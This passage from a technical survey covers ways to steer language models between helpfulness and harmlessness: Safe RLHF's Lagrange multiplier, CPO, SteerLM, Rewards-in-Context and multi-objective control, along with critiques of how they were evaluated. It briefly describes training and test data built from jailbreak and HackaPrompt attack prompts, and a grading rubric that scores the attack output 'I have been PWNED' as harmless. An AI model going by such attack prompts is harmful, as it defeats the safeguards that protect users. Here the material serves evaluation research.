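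Adding 10 points to every helpfulness score would leave the weighted choice unchanged, because every total would rise by the same amount. But a target or limit set before the shift would no longer mark the same level of helpfulness. Bradley–Terry training learns only the differences between scores, so the zero point of an ordinary reward model is arbitrary. A minimum score of 0 is therefore meaningless until someone calibrates it against judgements of actual replies.

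*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) shows one way to choose a minimum harmlessness score. The study generated 20 replies to each prompt and scored them with a reward model whose harmlessness scores ran from −36 to 0. GPT-4 judged more than 90% of the replies scoring −12 or higher to be harmless, which makes −12 a plausible minimum. However, the minimum applies only to the score, and GPT-4 judged some of the replies above it to be harmful.

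### How Safe RLHF enforces a limit

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) brought limits into RLHF from an older branch of reinforcement learning that maximises a reward while keeping a separate cost within a limit.

1. Crowdworkers mark a response as safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They then rank pairs of responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.
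2. The helpfulness rankings train a reward model $R$. The harmlessness rankings train a cost model $C$, where a higher score means more harm. An extra term in the cost model's loss pushes harmful responses above zero and safe ones below it, so zero has a meaning.
3. Ideally, every response would have a cost of zero or less. Dai and colleagues consider this hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limit the average instead: maximise $\mathbb{E}[R]$ subject to $\mathbb{E}[C] \le \tau$.
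4. A penalty replaces the limit. The penalty's strength is a number $\lambda \ge 0$, called a **Lagrange multiplier**:

$$\max_\theta\, \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \mathbb{E}[R] - \lambda\,\big(\mathbb{E}[C] - \tau\big)$$

5. Training alternates between two updates. PPO improves the language model for the current $\lambda$, and then $\lambda$ changes according to a running average of recent costs:

$$\ln \lambda_{\text{new}} = \ln \lambda + \alpha\,\lambda\,\big(\mathbb{E}[C] - \tau\big)$$

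If responses are too harmful, the bracketed term is positive and the penalty grows. With $\lambda = 1$, a step size $\alpha$ of 0.04 and an average cost 2 points over the limit, $\lambda$ rises to about 1.08. If the average cost is 2 points under the limit, $\lambda$ falls to about 0.92, and training can put more weight on helpfulness.

Dai and colleagues also divide the combined loss by $1 + \lambda$, so the weights on reward and cost sum to one. At $\lambda = 1$, each weight is one half, and at $\lambda = 3$, reward has a weight of one quarter and cost three quarters. Setting a limit on the average cost therefore means that training adjusts the two weights until the average meets the limit.

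It therefore acts on single responses as a weight does. With the same three responses and a floor of 5 on average harmlessness, a model that gives A four times out of seven and C otherwise averages 6 for helpfulness and 5 for harmlessness. This meets the floor and beats B on helpfulness, so training leads to this mix rather than to B. The multiplier settles at 1, where A and C score equally. Because of the relaxation in step 3, more than half the replies can then have a harmlessness of 2. If the floor of 5 applied to every reply, the model would give B.

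Dai and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B, an early open chat model, with three rounds of the method, setting $\tau$ to 0 in the first round and −3 in the other two. Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of the original model's replies to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's. In comparisons, human raters also rated the final model more helpful. The multiplier doesn't account for all of the improvement, because from the second round the researchers also attacked the model themselves and added the successful prompts to the training set.

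A more direct test compared the first round of Safe RLHF with seven fixed penalties between 0.01 and 100. With GPT-4 as the judge, the very low and very high penalties improved one objective at the expense of the other, while the moderate ones (1 and 2) improved both, but by less than Safe RLHF did. In principle, a fixed penalty equal to Safe RLHF's final multiplier has the same best solution as Safe RLHF. So the advantage probably comes from how training reaches that solution, or the right penalty lay between the values tested. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) returns to a fixed penalty.

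Training with a limit also doesn't reward a model for doing better than the limit requires. If the starting model in Li and colleagues' comparison already met the limit, this could explain why Safe RLHF barely changed its harmlessness.

### Limits since Safe RLHF

Later methods apply the limit more strictly or need less computation to meet it. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) counts a response as safe only if its own cost is zero or less, whereas a limit on the average lets some responses exceed zero. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF offers no formal guarantee that the finished model meets its limit, and adds one that holds with high probability. This guarantee applies to the cost model's scores, so it doesn't cover harms that the cost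 model fails to detect.

Safe RLHF also requires training a reward model, a cost model and the language model itself. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) adapts DPO to the constrained problem to reduce the memory and computation this takes. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) handles several harmlessness requirements at once, such as limits on toxicity, deception and privacy violations. It also aims to keep the model within these limits during training, including in the trial versions used to collect feedback.

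All these limits are fixed before training, so users cannot yet set any of them. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls its threshold "user-specified", but the threshold does not appear in the language model's gradient and affects training only through the multiplier. Changing it after training would therefore have no effect on the finished model.

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) applies the limit when the model is used. The method leaves the language model unchanged, samples several replies and returns the one with the highest $R - \lambda C$, where $R$ is the reward and $C$ is the cost, a measure of harm. To find $\lambda$, it samples replies to a small set of calibration prompts. The average cost of the selected replies never rises as $\lambda$ increases, so a binary search (repeatedly halving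 the range) quickly finds the value at which the average just meets the limit. That value is the number of points of reward the system will give up to reduce the cost by one point. A new limit needs a new search but no retraining.

For a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, the search gave $\lambda = 0.6$. Smaller values broke the limit, and larger ones met it but lost more helpfulness than necessary. The guarantee still applies only to an average, and it depends on users' prompts resembling the calibration prompts. A company that calibrates on ordinary questions and then receives many hostile ones can't rely on the same $\lambda$.

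When GPT-4o-mini judged the replies, its scores hardly changed between no penalty, the calibrated penalty and one more than three times as strong. Chittepu and colleagues explain that the judge tends to merge helpfulness and harmlessness. Its ratings of the two had a correlation of 0.73, against 0.13 for the separate reward and cost models used in testing. They therefore recommend the separate models for checking a limit. The explanation is reasonable, but human readers may also merge the two qualities, in which case a user could adjust this control and notice no difference.

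### Matching the control to the use

*Pluralistic AI Alignment Requires Inference-Time Multi-Objective Control* separates objectives that people may trade off from constraints that should stay non-negotiable. Weights suit the objectives and limits suit the constraints, though whether harmlessness should be a limit depends partly on who may change it. Target scores suit qualities that a response can have too much or too little of.

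Few users will want to type in numbers, so an interface or another model has to translate their requests into settings. The settings below are invented and, apart from the reading age, use scales from 0 to 10.

| Use | Request in plain words | Setting | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quality with a right amount | "Explain this to a ten-year-old" | Target: reading age 10 | Whether the subject can be explained at that level |
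| A change from the last reply | "A bit more detail, please" | Target: detail 6, if the last reply scored 5 | Whether readers notice a one-point change |
| Qualities the user will trade off | "Accuracy matters twice as much to me as brevity" | Weights: accuracy 0.67, brevity 0.33 | Whether the two scorers have the same spread, and whether single replies are balanced |
| A minimum standard | "As helpful as possible, but suitable for a school" | Limit: harmlessness at least 8, helpfulness maximised | Whether the limit covers every reply or only the average |

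## Training a model on scored examples to follow target scores

Developers can train a model to follow target scores by scoring every response in a dataset, writing the scores into the prompt, and fine-tuning the model to reproduce the response. Users then put the scores they want in their prompts. Controllable preference optimisation (CPO), proposed by Guo and colleagues, starts this way and then adds a round of DPO in which the requested scores determine which of two responses is preferred.

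### Fine-tuning on labelled responses

CPO writes each score into the prompt as a short token, such as one meaning "helpfulness 5". If $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response and $c_1, \dots, c_m$ the scores, the loss for this stage is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CPSFT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y,c_1,\dots,c_m)}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid c_1,\dots,c_m,x)\big]$$

Training uses the ordinary fine-tuning loss, with each response's scores added to the input. Poor responses are useful training examples too, because a reply that scored 2 is a good example of what to write when the target score is 2.

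Guo and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B on 114,000 examples. About 60,000 were general conversations, included to make the model better at handling longer dialogues. The rest had one, two or three scores in balanced proportions, so training also included prompts that left some objectives unset.

Fine-tuning raises the probability of one response at a time, without showing the model another response to the same prompt that fits the target less well. The next stage adds this second response.

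### Preference pairs that depend on the target

For each response to a prompt, CPO computes a multi-preference value $R$:

$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \omega_i\, g_i, \qquad g_i = \begin{cases} -\lambda_i\,|p_i - c_i| & \text{if objective } i \text{ has a target} \\ p_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $p_i$ is the response's score on objective $i$, $c_i$ is the target score, $\omega_i$ is the objective's weight, and $\lambda_i$ sets the penalty for missing the target. The response with the higher $R$ is the preferred one in the pair.

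Suppose a detailed reply scores 5 for helpfulness and 2 for harmlessness, while a careful reply scores 3 and 5. Both objectives have a weight of 0.5, $\lambda$ is 1, and only harmlessness has a target.

| Harmlessness target | $R$ of the detailed reply | $R$ of the careful reply | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5 − 1.5 = 1.0 | 1.5 − 0 = 1.5 | Careful |
| 2 | 2.5 − 0 = 2.5 | 1.5 − 1.5 = 0 | Detailed |

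Each row becomes a training pair, with its target written into the prompt. The loss is that of DPO, except that both models now see the targets $c$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CDPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,c,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid c,x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid c,x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid c,x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid c,x)}\right)\right]$$

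The two rows rank the same replies in opposite orders. If the model ignored the target, the two rows would update it in opposite directions, so it can lower the loss on both only by using the target. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the fine-tuned model from the previous stage. Guo and colleagues trained on 120,000 pairs.

Whether the winner changes depends on $\lambda$, which Guo and colleagues report setting to 0.5. With a target of 5, the detailed reply's $R$ then rises to 1.75 while the careful reply's stays at 1.5. The detailed reply wins at both targets, so the model learns from this pair to answer a request for maximum harmlessness with the more harmful reply. The careful reply wins at the top target only if $\lambda$ is above two thirds. Before training, a developer should count how many pairs change winner when the target changes, because the model learns little about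 control from the others.

### Targets at the ends of the scale

No response can score above 5, so for a top target the distance penalty is just the score plus a constant:

$$-\lambda\,|p - 5| = \lambda p - 5\lambda$$

The constant is the same for both responses in a pair, so it doesn't affect which one ranks higher. A top target therefore gives the same ranking as a weighted sum. In the example, the weighted sum with no target is 3.5 for the detailed reply and 4.0 for the careful one, the same gap of 0.5 as with a target of 5 and $\lambda = 1$. With $\lambda = 0.5$, requesting the highest harmlessness gives harmlessness half the weight it has when no target is set for it.

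Setting an objective's target to the lowest score gives that objective a negative weight, since $-\lambda\,|p-1| = \lambda - \lambda p$. For harmlessness, this trains the model to prefer the more harmful reply, so it matters who is allowed to set a low target. A fixed weight can express a target at either end of the scale, but not one in between.

CPO's harmlessness control has no settings in between, because of how Guo and colleagues built their safety data. UltraFeedback, their source of helpfulness and honesty scores from 1 to 5, had no safety data, so they created a dataset called UltraSafety:

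1. They took 1,000 harmful instructions from two existing collections and had a language model produce another 2,000 from them.
2. They checked published jailbreak prompts (text designed to get round a model's safety training) by hand, kept 830, and attached one to each instruction.
3. For each instruction, they collected four responses from a pool of 16 models that varied in how safe they were.
4. GPT-4 rated each response 1 if it was harmless and 0 if it was harmful.

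The harmlessness tokens for 5 and 1 stand for these two ratings, so the control is a switch with two positions.

A pair like the one in the example needs helpfulness and harmlessness scores for the same responses. UltraFeedback supplies the helpfulness scores and UltraSafety the harmlessness scores, but Guo and colleagues don't explain which responses had both. If few did, the model learned each control mainly from a different kind of prompt and got little training in trading one quality for the other.

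### How far the targets move the model

Guo and colleagues tested this control by changing one target score at a time after each of three kinds of training. GPT-4 graded the replies from 1 to 10.

| Target | Helpfulness, labelled fine-tuning only | Helpfulness, then ordinary DPO | Helpfulness, full CPO | Honesty, full CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.48 | 6.46 | 1.29 | 5.36 |
| 2 | 5.55 | 6.53 | 2.12 | 6.86 |
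| 3 | 6.11 | 6.51 | 5.33 | 6.32 |
| 4 | 6.50 | 6.81 | 6.87 | 8.34 |
| 5 | 6.63 | 6.83 | 6.92 | 8.80 |

Labelled fine-tuning gives modest control over helpfulness, and ordinary DPO then removes most of it, presumably because its pairs favour the better reply whatever the target. CPO widens the range from about 2 points to almost 6, but nearly all of the extra range is at the low end. At the top target, CPO scores 6.92 and ordinary DPO scores 6.83, so a user who wants the most helpful answer gains very little.

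The scores also change unevenly as the targets rise. Helpfulness rises by 3.2 points between targets 2 and 3 but hardly changes between 4 and 5, and honesty falls between 2 and 3. Harmlessness rises from 1.56 at its low setting to 7.64 at its high one.

One published example suggests that the helpfulness target partly controls length. When asked for the opening paragraph of a story about a character who wakes up able to time travel, the model wrote four plain sentences at target 3 and a long, ornate passage at target 5. Many readers might prefer the shorter version for an opening paragraph.

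### The headline result

The main comparison measures helpfulness on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions, and honesty on HaluEval 2.0, which tests for invented facts. It measures harmlessness with 200 attack prompts from HackaPrompt, a competition in tricking language models. GPT-4 graded every row except the last, and the overall score is the average of the three scores.

| Model or setting | Helpfulness | Honesty | Harmlessness | Overall |
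|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Open models trained on other data** | | | | |
| WizardLM-7B | 5.09 | 7.34 | 5.04 | 5.82 |
| Zephyr-7B-beta | 7.27 | 7.96 | 2.63 | 5.95 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 7.56 | 8.86 | 3.75 | 6.72 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 6.51 | 7.70 | 6.55 | 6.92 |
| **Mistral-7B trained on CPO's data** | | | | |
| Fine-tuning only | 6.53 | 8.20 | 2.58 | 5.77 |
| PPO | 6.65 | 8.14 | 2.96 | 5.92 |
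| DPO | 5.99 | 8.02 | 5.14 | 6.38 |
| Curry-DPO | 6.90 | 8.22 | 5.02 | 6.71 |
| CPO's labelled fine-tuning only | 6.43 | 8.50 | 5.18 | 6.70 |
| CPO, helpfulness target 5 | 7.11 | 8.30 | 3.37 | 6.26 |
| CPO, honesty target 5 | 6.22 | 8.66 | 5.27 | 6.71 |
| CPO, harmlessness target 5 | 4.09 | 6.37 | 7.30 | 5.92 |
| CPO, best setting for each quality | 7.11 | 8.66 | 7.30 | 7.69 |
| The same, graded by people | 7.05 | 8.55 | 7.12 | 7.56 |

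The headline score of 7.69 combines the helpfulness score from one setting, the honesty score from another and the harmlessness score from a third. Individually, the three settings average 6.26, 6.71 and 5.92, so the best of them only ties with Curry-DPO, which trains on the objectives in separate rounds.

The honesty setting beats plain DPO on all three qualities, and the helpfulness setting beats both PPO and fine-tuning alone on all three. But none of the three settings beats Curry-DPO on every quality. Mistral-7B-Instruct, which has no such control, beats CPO's helpfulness setting on all three qualities, and Llama 2 Chat has a higher overall score than any single CPO setting. Those two models had different training data, so comparing them with CPO gives only weak evidence about the method, but it is useful to someone choosing a model.

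When harmlessness is set to its top target, helpfulness and honesty both score lower than for any other model or setting in the table. If training mostly paired the harmlessness token with attack prompts, the model would have learned to write guarded replies whenever the token appears, even to ordinary questions, which would explain the low scores.

The 7.69 figure would be a fair estimate for a system that could recognise the kind of prompt it had received and choose the right target. The baselines were given no hint about the kind of prompt. A fairer comparison would add an instruction to their prompts, such as a request to put safety first, or use a separate DPO model for each test. The results support the claim that one model can change its balance between goals, but not that CPO has a single setting that beats the alternatives on every test.

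GPT-4 also supplied scores for the training data, so CPO may have trained the model to fit GPT-4's scoring in particular. The published harmlessness rubric counts the output "I have been PWNED" as harmless, although printing that phrase was the goal of many HackaPrompt attacks. A successful attack could therefore receive a good harmlessness score.

Guo and colleagues also graded the replies to each benchmark for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. They report that CPO balanced the three better than DPO or a model trained only on the highest-rated responses. Grading the same replies on all three goals avoids combining scores from different prompts, but they again changed the target scores to suit the benchmark.

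### Several targets at once

The most relevant test of the main claim would set all three targets to 5 and run all three benchmarks. Guo and colleagues trained on examples with two and three scores but don't report results for this test, even in their appendices. Several targets appear together in only two places in the paper.

One example compares two replies to a question about hiding money from law enforcement. When the targets for helpfulness and honesty are set to 5, the reply lists offshore accounts, shell companies and cryptocurrency as options. When harmlessness is also set to 5, the reply contains a warning that hiding money is illegal and advice on legal ways to manage wealth. The added target clearly changes the reply, but this is only one prompt, and the second reply helps only with a different task from the one the user asked about.

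The other experiment is a sensitivity analysis with targets for helpfulness and honesty. Changing $\omega$ had little effect on control over helpfulness, but very high or low values made honesty worse. Raising $\lambda$ strengthened control, while quality first improved and then declined. Guo and colleagues recommend 0.4 for both, although they say they built their training pairs with $\omega = 1/3$ and $\lambda = 0.5$. Neither experiment tests a conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness across many prompts.

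The human evaluation also did not test the control itself, because no annotator chose a target and judged whether the reply matched it. Annotators graded a sample of CPO's outputs, and Guo and colleagues report that these grades were 91% similar to GPT-4's on MT-Bench, 94% on HaluEval and 98% on HackaPrompt. This is some evidence that GPT-4 graded CPO's replies reasonably. But the annotators did not grade the baselines, so the evaluation cannot confirm that people would prefer CPO to them.

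### SteerLM, an earlier version without pairs

Labelled fine-tuning is older than CPO. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *SteerLM*, used it at the chip company NVIDIA as an alternative to RLHF, with seven attributes that included quality, humour and toxicity. The method has four steps:

1. Train an attribute prediction model on responses that people have scored. It reads a prompt and a response and writes out the seven scores as whole numbers from 0 to 9.
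2. Use this model to score a larger collection of responses.
3. Fine-tune a language model to produce each response from its prompt and scores.
4. Ask the fine-tuned model for responses with a quality of 9, score what it actually writes, and fine-tune it again on the results.

The loss in step 3 is essentially the same as in CPO's first stage. The human scores came from Open Assistant, a volunteer project with 48,800 conversations. Dong and colleagues used the attribute predictor to add 348,600 conversations from HH-RLHF, which had no such scores.

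Training on labels improved the model even with the settings fixed. GPT-4 scored answers to 80 prompts, and a 43-billion-parameter model trained on the Open Assistant conversations without labels received 79.7% of ChatGPT-3.5's total score. Adding the human labels raised this to 96.2%, and the complete method reached 104.2%. Dong and colleagues note that GPT-4 tends to prefer longer answers, and SteerLM's averaged 1,906 characters against ChatGPT's 1,193. Human annotators also preferred SteerLM, by a slightly smaller margin.

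The evidence for control is weaker. The test used the opening turns of 100 conversations in which people had tried to provoke bad behaviour. The average toxicity score was 0.063 with the toxicity setting at 0, and rose to 0.086, 0.096 and 0.104 at settings of 3, 6 and 9. Because the score rose at every step, Kendall's tau would be 1, but moving the setting across its whole range changed the score by only 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1.

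Humour changed more abruptly. When told "Tell me a joke" at settings of 6 or below, the model said it didn't know any, and at 9 it told one. Asked for a good way to spend a day, it listed activities at low settings. At 6 it added a reminder to brush your teeth, and at 9 it flirted with the user. These are single examples, but they suggest that equal steps in the setting don't produce equal changes in the reply.

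Later work at NVIDIA changed both the data and the training. *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) dropped the final round of fine-tuning because it brought minimal gains. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) introduced SteerLM 2.0, which adds a training step meant to make responses match the requested scores more closely. *Steerable by Design* (2026) still uses prompts in SteerLM's format as a baseline.

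### Rewards-in-Context and the choice of target

In *Rewards-in-Context* (RiC), Yang, Pan and colleagues (2024) put reward model scores into the prompt instead of human or GPT-4 ratings. They rescale each reward to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across the dataset, and write it to one decimal place. Fine-tuning then works as in SteerLM.

Most responses in HH-RLHF have middling scores, with few examples close to the Pareto front. RiC therefore generates its own:

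1. Pick a prompt and set every reward target to its maximum except one, which gets a random value.
2. Have the model respond, and score the response.
3. Discard any response that falls below a threshold on every reward. The threshold is the level that 70% of responses fail to exceed.
4. Label the remaining responses with the scores they achieved, add some of the original data, and fine-tune again.

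Labelling each response with the score it achieved makes even a failed attempt a correct training example. If the target was 4 and the response scored 1.5, the model trains on that response as an example of a 1.5.

Users of RiC choose weights, and the system converts them into target scores. A linear conversion works badly because rewards run from roughly −4 to 4, so equal weights set a target of 0 on both objectives, which is an average response. A user who wants a balance between helpfulness and harmlessness presumably wants a response that is good on both.

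Yang and colleagues derive better targets from a simplified optimisation problem. They let $z_i$ be the reward obtained on objective $i$, scaled from 0 to 1, and choose the values that solve

$$\max_z \sum_i w_i z_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Big(\sum_i z_i^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p} \le 1$$

The constraint is an assumption about which combinations are reachable. With two objectives and $p=2$, it makes the front a quarter circle. As $p$ approaches infinity, the front becomes a square, and the solution requests the maximum on everything regardless of the weights. Yang and colleagues adjust that solution so that it responds to the user. Any of the $N$ objectives with a weight of at least $1/N$ gets its maximum, and the target for each of the others falls in proportion to its weight:

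$$f_i(w_i) = \begin{cases} r_i^{\max} & w_i \ge 1/N \\ N w_i\,(r_i^{\max} - r_i^{\min}) + r_i^{\min} & w_i < 1/N \end{cases}$$

For rewards between −4 and 4, the three conversions give these targets.

| Weights (helpfulness, harmlessness) | Linear | Quarter circle ($p=2$) | RiC's adjusted rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 | 1.7, 1.7 | 4, 4 |
| 0.7, 0.3 | 1.6, −1.6 | 3.4, −0.8 | 4, 0.8 |
| 1, 0 | 4, −4 | 4, −4 | 4, −4 |

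In experiments, the quarter circle and the adjusted rule performed about equally well, and both did better than the linear conversion. Despite its derivation, the adjusted rule doesn't guarantee a reachable target. If scores followed a normal distribution, about one response in 30,000 would reach 4 on a given reward, and one that reached 4 on both would be far rarer. With equal weights, the target therefore serves as a direction, and the method depends on the model getting as close to it as it can.

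RiC takes much less compute to train than RLHF or Rewarded Soups. For two objectives on Llama 2 7B, fine-tuning on labelled data took 54 GPU hours, or 153 with two rounds of generated data. Training five separate models with RLHF, one for each set of weights, took 1,477 hours, and Rewarded Soups took 623. RiC also achieved better trade-offs between objectives than both methods on the assistant and summarisation tasks. But the same reward models labelled the training data and scored the test outputs, so this advantage may not hold with other scorers.

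The examples show a drawback of trusting the scorer. When a user asks how to use a fake identity to get a job as a bank teller, the model lists documents to forge if all the weight is on helpfulness. If all the weight is on harmlessness, it asks what a fake identity is and says it isn't sure it understands. The training data, HH-RLHF, has a similar fault, since many of its "harmless" examples are nonsense or other failed replies.

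### What the labels need to contain

All three methods depend on scored responses, but they get the scores from different places.

| Method | Source of the scores | Training data |
|---|---|---|
| SteerLM | A predictor trained on human ratings, seven attributes from 0 to 9 | About 400,000 conversations |
| RiC | Two or three reward models, to one decimal place | HH-RLHF for the assistant task, with 20,000 generated responses per extra round |
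| CPO | GPT-4 for helpfulness and honesty (1 to 5), harmless or harmful for safety | 114,000 examples, then 120,000 pairs |

**Rare combinations** of scores are unavoidable with many attributes. SteerLM's seven attributes with ten levels each allow 10 million combinations, far more than the number of conversations in its training data. Dong and colleagues therefore request only combinations that already occur in the data when they generate new responses. This keeps the requests realistic but doesn't teach the model the missing combinations. RiC targets sparse areas near the Pareto front, which works only to the extent that the model can already produce responses there. CPO doesn't generate new responses between its stages, so it is limited to the differences among the four responses available for each instruction.

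A developer can find gaps in the data before training by counting the examples at each combination of scores. If an interface offers a combination with almost no examples, the model has to extrapolate from examples with other scores.

**Noisy labels** teach the model that the same target means different things in different examples. In SteerLM's tests, replacing human labels with the predictor's raised the score by 4.6 percentage points. Dong and colleagues attribute this to the predictor averaging out differences between strict and lenient annotators. But a predictor cannot fix an error that most annotators share.

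To reduce noise in the ratings, Wang and colleagues had at least three people rate each of the 21,362 responses in their HelpSteer2 dataset. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. For helpfulness, agreement rose from 0.47 in the initial collection to 0.71 after clearer guidelines and stricter checks, and to 0.79 after they removed the responses people disagreed about most. For coherence, it reached only 0.43. They excluded about half of all the annotations in the process. This approach therefore requires many extra annotations, and removing disputed responses also removes some cases where people reasonably want different things.

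CPO treats the preferred reply in each HH-RLHF harmlessness pair as harmless, but Chehbouni and colleagues found that many of these replies are only the less harmful of two bad ones. CPO's training examples for high harmlessness targets therefore probably included some harmful replies.

Labels from reward models can also be inconsistent without any human error. Wang and colleagues point out that Bradley–Terry training allows the scores for each prompt to shift by a different amount, so scores can be compared only within a prompt. A target score, however, has to mean the same thing on every prompt. If RiC's scorers were trained on comparisons, as reward models usually are, a harmlessness score of 1.5 could describe a safe reply to one question and a risky reply to another. Ratings on a fixed scale, like those in HelpSteer2, avoid this problem.

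**Strongly correlated scores** prevent the model from learning what each control does separately. In HelpSteer2, helpfulness and correctness have a correlation of 0.94, so very few responses score much higher on one than on the other. A user who changed only the correctness target would be asking for a combination that is rare in the training data. Verbosity is a much better candidate for a separate control because its correlation with helpfulness is only 0.06.

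Yang and colleagues tested this with two pairs of rewards. The first pair came from reward models trained on similar data and had a correlation of 0.60. The second pair measured the length and reading level of summaries and had a correlation of 0.35. RiC produced no clear front for either pair, and its outputs seemed to follow one reward and not the other. This hardly matters for two near-identical reward models, since a single control would do. But a user might well want to set length and reading level separately, and even a moderate correlation between them was enough to cause the problem.

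The model may also lose fluency as it learns to follow the labels. When *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024) reimplemented SteerLM for dialogue, the model moved far from its fine-tuned starting point and its text had very high perplexity, meaning that a language model assigns it very low probability. The reimplementation used different data and a different training schedule from the original, so SteerLM itself may not be the cause. But unlike RLHF and DPO, labelled fine-tuning has no penalty for moving away from the starting model, so developers should check fluency at every setting, especially rare ones.

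## Training one model to follow any set of weights

The most direct way to let users set weights is to train a separate model for each weighting, using the weighted sum of the reward scores as its reward. Researchers call this MORLHF, for multi-objective RLHF. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) did this with Llama 2 7B for two objectives and eleven weightings, with the weight on one objective going from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. The eleven runs took 101.94 GPU hours, or about 9.3 each. With three objectives, the same spacing gives 66 weightings, which would take about 610 GPU hours at that rate.

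A single preference-conditioned model avoids this cost by learning many weightings in one run. Each training step has four parts:

1. Draw a weighting $w$ at random from a distribution $p$.
2. Give the model a prompt together with $w$, as text or through its parameters.
3. Score the reply with each reward model and take the weighted sum as its reward.
4. Update the model to raise that reward, usually with PPO.

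Over many steps, this maximises the average weighted reward:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{w \sim p}\big[J_w(\theta)\big], \qquad J_w(\theta) = \sum_i w_i\, \mathbb{E}\big[r_i(x,y)\big]$$

The same reply can earn a high reward under one weighting and a low one under another, so the model earns the most reward by changing its replies with $w$. Labelled fine-tuning, as in RiC, only imitates replies that already exist, whereas reinforcement learning can move the model towards better ones. Maximising the weighted sum can still miss single replies that balance the goals, as it does with separate models.

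A weight of exactly 0 removes an objective from the reward, so training doesn't penalize the model for getting worse at it. Lee and colleagues note that the model may then miss ways to improve on that objective without making the other worse. A developer could avoid this by limiting the slider to the range 0.05 to 0.95.

### Where the weights enter

Three earlier single-model methods differ mainly in how the model receives the weights and how the weights are sampled during training. The descriptions here are based on those of Lee and colleagues, whose own method competes with all three.

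**Panacea** (2024) builds the user's weights into the model's parameters. It uses a form of LoRA, a technique that freezes the original network and trains a small added matrix in each layer. Panacea splits each added matrix into separate directions and sets the strengths of some of them to the user's weights. During training, it samples weightings uniformly, with extra samples that give one objective all the weight.

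**Conditional Language Policy** (2024) keeps several copies of parameters and mixes them in proportions that depend on the weights. It also draws weightings uniformly. The paper found that a simpler version with the weights in the prompt was particularly sensitive to the distribution of weightings, and followed the weights better when that distribution was narrower.

**MO-ODPO** (2025) draws weights at random during training and puts them in the prompt. The model writes two replies, and the one with the higher weighted sum of reward scores becomes the preferred reply in the ordinary DPO loss. A tuned setting controls how strongly the draws favour balanced weights, and its best value differed between two benchmarks.

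Like CPO's preference pairs, MO-ODPO's pairs teach control only when changing the setting changes which reply is preferred, which can't happen if one reply is better on both objectives. When Lee and colleagues reimplemented MO-ODPO on Llama 2 7B with LoRA, different weights produced similar results, even after further epochs of training. The original experiments, which used a larger model, full fine-tuning and longer training, did produce a range of results. Lee and colleagues therefore attribute the failure to their own experimental setup and suggest that the method depends on how steerable the starting model is.

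### Multi-objective control: rewards that match the weights

He and colleagues' method, multi-objective control (MOC), puts a marker and a weight for each objective in front of the prompt. Training draws from eleven weightings in steps of 0.1. Besides maximising the weighted sum, MOC penalises the model when its average rewards are too far from the weights themselves:

$$\max_\theta\; c_1\, w^\top J(\theta, w) \;-\; c_2\,\max\big(0,\; \mathrm{MSE}(\mathbb{E}[R],\, w) - \phi\big), \qquad c_1 + c_2 = 1$$

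Here $J$ contains the PPO objective for each reward, $R$ contains the rescaled rewards, and MSE is the mean squared difference between rewards and weights. The penalty is zero within the tolerance $\phi$, which is 0.1.

MOC recalculates $c_1$ and $c_2$ during training with a **min-norm step**. If $g_1$ is the gradient that raises the weighted reward and $g_2$ the gradient that reduces the penalty, the step finds the shortest mixture of the two:

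$$\min_{c_1,\,c_2}\; \|c_1 g_1 + c_2 g_2\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad c_1 + c_2 = 1,\;\; c_1, c_2 \ge 0$$

Désidéri showed that this mixture either improves both terms or is zero. For the conflicting gradients in the earlier example, $g_1 = (3, 0)$ and $g_2 = (-1, 1)$, the solution is $c_1 = 0.29$ and $c_2 = 0.71$, which gives a step of about (0.18, 0.71). This step improves both terms at the same rate, 0.53, although $g_1$ is more than twice as long as $g_2$.

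Calculating two gradients for a model with 7 billion parameters takes a lot of compute, so MOC replaces them with advantages, which measure how much better an output was than expected and need no extra gradient calculation. He and colleagues justify this by arguing that the new problem minimises an upper bound on the original one, but minimising a bound does not guarantee improvement on both terms. The last step of the proof also appears to be wrong, because it drops a division by the old model's probability for the output. Dividing by a probability can only make a positive number larger, so dropping the division can't produce an upper bound. The evidence for using advantages in place of gradients is therefore mainly experimental.

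### How scaling changes the meaning of a weight

Treating a reward as comparable with a weight requires a common scale. MOC rescales each raw reward $r$ using its running average and standard deviation:

$$R = \frac{r - r_{\text{mean}}}{2\,r_{\text{std}}} + 1$$

An average reply has a rescaled reward of 1. A weight of 1 sets the target at the average reward, a weight of 0.5 one standard deviation below it, and a weight of 0 two below. When both weights are 0.5, an average reply exceeds both targets by 0.5. The mean squared difference is 0.25, which is above the tolerance, so the penalty pushes both rewards down while the weighted sum pushes both up.

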